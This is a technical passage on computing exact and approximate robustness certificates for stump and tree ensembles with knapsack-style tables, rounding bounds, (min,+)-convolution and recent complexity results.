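Under ℓ2, a 1% slack requires 946 steps for 20 active features and 38,956 for 784, about half as many as under ℓ1. However, each free step lets a feature move farther: with 38,956 steps, by 1/197 of the budget, compared with 1/78,300 in the ℓ1 table. The guarantee still holds because the squares of 784 such movements add up to 2% of $\epsilon^2$.

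The norm has the opposite effect when the table must be computed without rounding. If every distance is a multiple of 0.01 and the budget is 0.3, an exact table needs 30 columns under ℓ1, 900 under ℓ2 and 27,000 under ℓ3, because squares of hundredths have four decimal places and cubes have six.

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues scale distances by a power of ten, so the precision can change only by factors of ten. Rounding a distance down understates it by less than one step, so an attack on $m$ trees that appears to fit the budget can exceed it by less than $m$ steps. With 125 trees and an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, four decimal places give 1,500 steps and a slack of up to 8.3% of the budget. A fifth decimal place reduces the slack to 0.83% but raises the number of steps to 15,000 and, if each tree has 32 leaves, the number of comparisons from 6 million to 60 million. The method would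 still be sound if the scale were not a power of ten, so a step of 0.000012 could be used to get a 1% slack with 12,500 steps.

### Memory and arithmetic

Computing the bound requires only one row in memory. Each entry depends on entries in the row above that are in the same column or further left, so a program can fill the row from right to left and overwrite it. For 78,300 steps in double precision, the row takes 0.6 megabytes. Keeping all 784 rows, which makes it easy to reconstruct the worst attack, takes about 490 megabytes.

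Training needs more tables because Wang and colleagues evaluate new stumps on a feature using the table for all the other features. Each training example therefore needs up to $T+1$ different tables. With 10,000 examples, 20 stumps and 60 steps, the last rows of these tables take about 100 megabytes.

Inside the table, floating-point errors accumulate in the margins, because each row adds another term, but not in the budget, because step counts are whole numbers. If the absolute values of 784 terms add up to 100, the sum can be wrong by about $9 \times 10^{-12}$ in double precision and by about 0.005 in single precision. The verifier can subtract this error from the final bound, or set the processor to round every addition down.

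### Rounding the losses instead of the budget

The table can also have a column for each unit of lost margin and store the lowest cost of losing that much, as in the attack on spam filters. Let $m$ be the original margin, $v_j$ the loss from changing feature $j$, and $\mu$ the unit. An attack succeeds if its losses add up to at least $m$. A certificate must again round the losses up:

$$\sum_j \Big\lceil \frac{v_j}{\mu} \Big\rceil \;\ge\; \sum_j \frac{v_j}{\mu} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\mu}.$$

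The left side is a whole number, so it is also at least $m/\mu$ rounded up, and the verifier can use this rounded value as the target. The input is robust if the lowest cost of reaching the target exceeds the budget.

In the earlier example with a margin of 6, the losses are 3, 2.5 and 2 and the costs are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. With a unit of 0.5, the losses are 6, 5 and 4 steps and the target is 12. Reaching it takes all three changes, at a cost of 1.10, which is the exact distance to a wrong answer. With a unit of 1, the losses round up to 3, 3 and 2 steps and the target is 6. The first two changes now seem to be enough, so the table gives a cost of 0.80 and fails to certify a budget of 1.0. Rounding down with a unit of 4 would make every loss zero and wrongly certify any budget.

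Rounding up overstates each changed feature's loss by less than $\mu$, so the table certifies every input whose worst-case margin is at least $k\mu$, where $k$ is the most features an attack within the budget can change. If $k$ is 784 and the error may be at most 1% of the original margin, the table needs 78,400 columns, about as many as the budget grid. But the costs stay exact, so the number of columns doesn't depend on the norm.

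A model's owner can remove the rounding error by putting the stump outputs on a grid before deployment, as Horváth and colleagues did for smoothed ensembles. If all outputs are multiples of 0.01 and the margin is 6, 600 columns give the exact answer for any number of features. With 784 single-threshold features, this takes fewer than a million comparisons.

Approximation schemes for knapsack also round values. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme returns a packing worth at least $1/(1+\delta)$ of the optimum, in time polynomial in the input length and in $1/\delta$. In *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) round down the values they report, so that some set of items always achieves them. Rounding down gives a lower bound on the optimum, but a certificate needs an upper bound, which the approximation guarantee supplies. If the scheme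 returns a packing worth $V$, no packing is worth more than $(1+\delta)V$, so the worst-case margin is at least $m - (1+\delta)V$.

For the three items in the first section, the best packing is worth 10 and the next best 9, so a scheme with $\delta$ of 10% or less must return the best one. If the original margin is 10.5, the certified margin is 0.1 for $\delta = 4\%$ and −0.5 for $\delta = 10\%$. Robust inputs that are closer to being fragile therefore need more precision to certify.

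These schemes also limit the effect of dimension on the error. They merge features in pairs, then merge the results, and round the values in each merged list by a small percentage. For 784 features this takes ten rounds, so a total error of 1% allows about 0.1% per round. If the total loss is at most 1,000 times the smallest single loss, a merged list needs about 6,900 entries, however many features there are. But merging two such lists directly can take 48 million comparisons, so for 784 single-threshold features the plain table is probably still faster.

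### When a simpler method is enough

Sorting gives an exact solution when every change uses the same amount of the budget, as under ℓ0. It also works on a grid when each further step on a feature does no more damage than the one before. The attacker then takes the most damaging steps first and never has a reason to revise an earlier choice.

When each feature has one threshold, the error of the fractional relaxation is less than the margin lost from the one feature it splits, so the bound gets tighter as the loss is spread over more features. If each of 784 features accounts for at most 1% of the original margin, the error is below 1% of that margin, and the verifier only has to sort 784 ratios. Leaving out the split feature gives a feasible attack. The verifier can compute the bound and this attack first, and build a table only if the bound doesn't certify the input and the attack doesn't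 change the prediction.

With few features, an exact search can take less work than a fine grid. For 20 features with one threshold each, the verifier splits the features into two halves and lists the 1,024 combinations of changes in each. It sorts both lists by how much of the budget each combination uses. Then, for each combination in one list, it finds the most damaging combination in the other that keeps the total within budget. This takes a few tens of thousands of operations, compared with 76,000 for the table at 1% slack, and has no rounding error. But the lists double in length with every two added features, and for 60 features each would have about a billion entries.

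An integer solver is useful for inputs that the faster methods leave undecided, especially in larger models where one feature can account for much of the margin. On MNIST 2 vs 6, running it only on the 9.69% of inputs that the table did not certify would give the exact verified error in about a ninth of the time, if those inputs are no harder than average.

### Each row is a (min,+)-convolution

The (min,+)-convolution of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the list

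$$(u \star v)[k] = \min_{i+j=k} \big(u[i] + v[j]\big).$$

For example, (5, 3, 2) and (4, 1, 0) give (9, 6, 4, 3, 2). The recursion with free steps combines the row above with the new feature's list of worst-case values in the same way. If both lists are numbered from zero, the "+1" disappears. The direct method takes a number of steps proportional to $P^2$, so a faster convolution would speed up a table that tries every split.

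Researchers have found such algorithms, most of them in the autumn of 2026. *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) derives a convolution algorithm with exponent 1.9601 from faster methods for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The next table ignores logarithmic factors. In it, $n$ is the number of items, $w$ is the largest weight, $t$ is the target and $m$ is the length of the lists.

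| Problem | Before October 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (min,+)-convolution of whole numbers | $m^2$ | $m^{1.960}$ |
| The same, for monotone lists with values up to about $m$ | $m^{1.5}$ | $m^{1.5}$ |
| 0-1 knapsack, exact | $n + w^2$ | $n + w^{1.961}$ |
| 0-1 knapsack, value within a factor $1+\delta$ | $n + (1/\delta)^2$ | $n + (1/\delta)^{1.981}$ |
| The same, also allowing weight up to $(1+\delta)$ times the capacity | $n + (1/\delta)^{1.75}$ | $n + (1/\delta)^{1.75}$ |
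| Subset sum | $n + t$ | $n + t$ |

Bringmann and Jin independently found the exact bound of $n + w^2$ in 2024. Chen and colleagues obtained the approximation bound of $1.981$. *Parameterized Subset Sum for Integers and Solvable Permutation Groups* (2026) reports the subset-sum bound and also states that recent algorithms are almost linear in the largest input number.

The new convolution algorithms do not help with stump ensembles. With 78,300 steps, a convolution with exponent 1.9601 would take fewer operations than trying one split per level only if a single feature had about 50,000 thresholds. This ignores constant factors, which *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* describes as "enormous" for its own algorithm. Even for smooth terms, whose value can change at every step, $P^{1.9601}$ is 64% of $P^2$ at this size. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan,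 Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler route to fast convolution, but it is also a theoretical advance and not a tested program.

The exact knapsack algorithms have a similar problem. If no feature uses more than 5% of a 78,300-step budget, $w$ is 3,915 and $w^2$ is about 15 million, well below the table's 123 million comparisons. But one of the sharpest earlier bounds that Zhou lists multiplies this by $\log^3 w$, which is about 1,700 here. These algorithms also either include an item or leave it out, so they do not directly cover features with several useful thresholds.

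Two special cases look more useful for certification. In the first, the worst-case values of one feature form a convex list, meaning each further step does no more damage than the last, and an update takes time proportional to $P$. Chen and colleagues use such an update in their scheme. This update would achieve the $O(Pd+T)$ time discussed above, but a stump's term is flat before it drops, so its list is usually not convex.

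The values in each row of the budget table also never increase as the budget grows. If the verifier rounds every worst-case value down to one of about $P$ levels, it can use the faster algorithm for monotone lists. At 78,300 steps, $P^{1.5}$ is about 22 million, while checking every split in one row takes 3.1 billion comparisons. Rounding 784 terms lowers the bound by at most 1% of the range of margins. Logarithmic and constant factors would reduce the gain, and a feature would need more than about 280 thresholds to benefit.

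Many of the new algorithms are randomised, which matters more for a certificate than for an attack. Chen and colleagues check the result of each convolution, so every packing they report is valid even if a call fails. But a failed call can miss the best packing, and the verifier would then underestimate the strongest attack and could certify a fragile input. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. The 3SUM algorithm in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* is deterministic for whole numbers, but the 0-1 knapsack algorithm derived from it is randomised.

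### What the refuted hypotheses supported

The (min,+)-convolution hypothesis, that no algorithm improves on $m^2$ by a fixed power of $m$, has been refuted. It implied that no approximation scheme could be much faster than $(n + 1/\delta)^2$, and the exponent of 1.981 is already below that limit. *Min-Plus Convolution Lower Bounds via a Higher-Order BSG Theorem* (2026) also used the hypothesis, together with an assumption from additive combinatorics, to argue that $m^{1.5}$ is the best possible time for monotone lists. That argument no longer supports the bound.

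The limits on subset sum, the special case of knapsack in which every item's value equals its weight, rested on a different assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT in which each condition has at most $k$ variables. It is the conjecture that for large $k$ no algorithm is much faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments of $n$ variables. Abboud, Bringmann, Hermelin and Shabtay showed in 2022 that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can solve subset sum with $n$ items and target $t$ in time $t^{1-\varepsilon}2^{o(n)}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. This suggested that the known running time, which is nearly proportional to $t$, was close to optimal.

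In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which covers only 3-SAT, with an algorithm that takes roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for each fixed $k$. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this gives nothing new for subset sum, whose best general algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The limit on subset sum has lost its support, but it may still be true, and the refutation does not make any certification table smaller.

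A weaker limit still follows from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithm does not contradict. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to this hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps on formulas of length $L$. The textbook translation of 3-SAT into subset sum produces numbers with about as many digits as the formula has variables and conditions. Applying the paper's method to that translation shows that, if the hypothesis is true, subset sum on numbers with $k$ digits cannot be solved in time $2^{k^{1-\varepsilon}}$, up to polynomial factors. Exact verification of stump ensembles under ℓ1 would then remain nearly exponential in the number of digits in the worst case.

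Nobody has proved an unconditional limit of this kind. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that researchers cannot yet prove that even one problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size.

Exact verification is still NP-hard, because the proof translates knapsack problems into stump ensembles and uses none of the refuted hypotheses. The new algorithm for k-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open. If a user accepts a fixed relative slack in the budget, the table can already be filled in time polynomial in the number of features, the number of thresholds and $1/\eta$.
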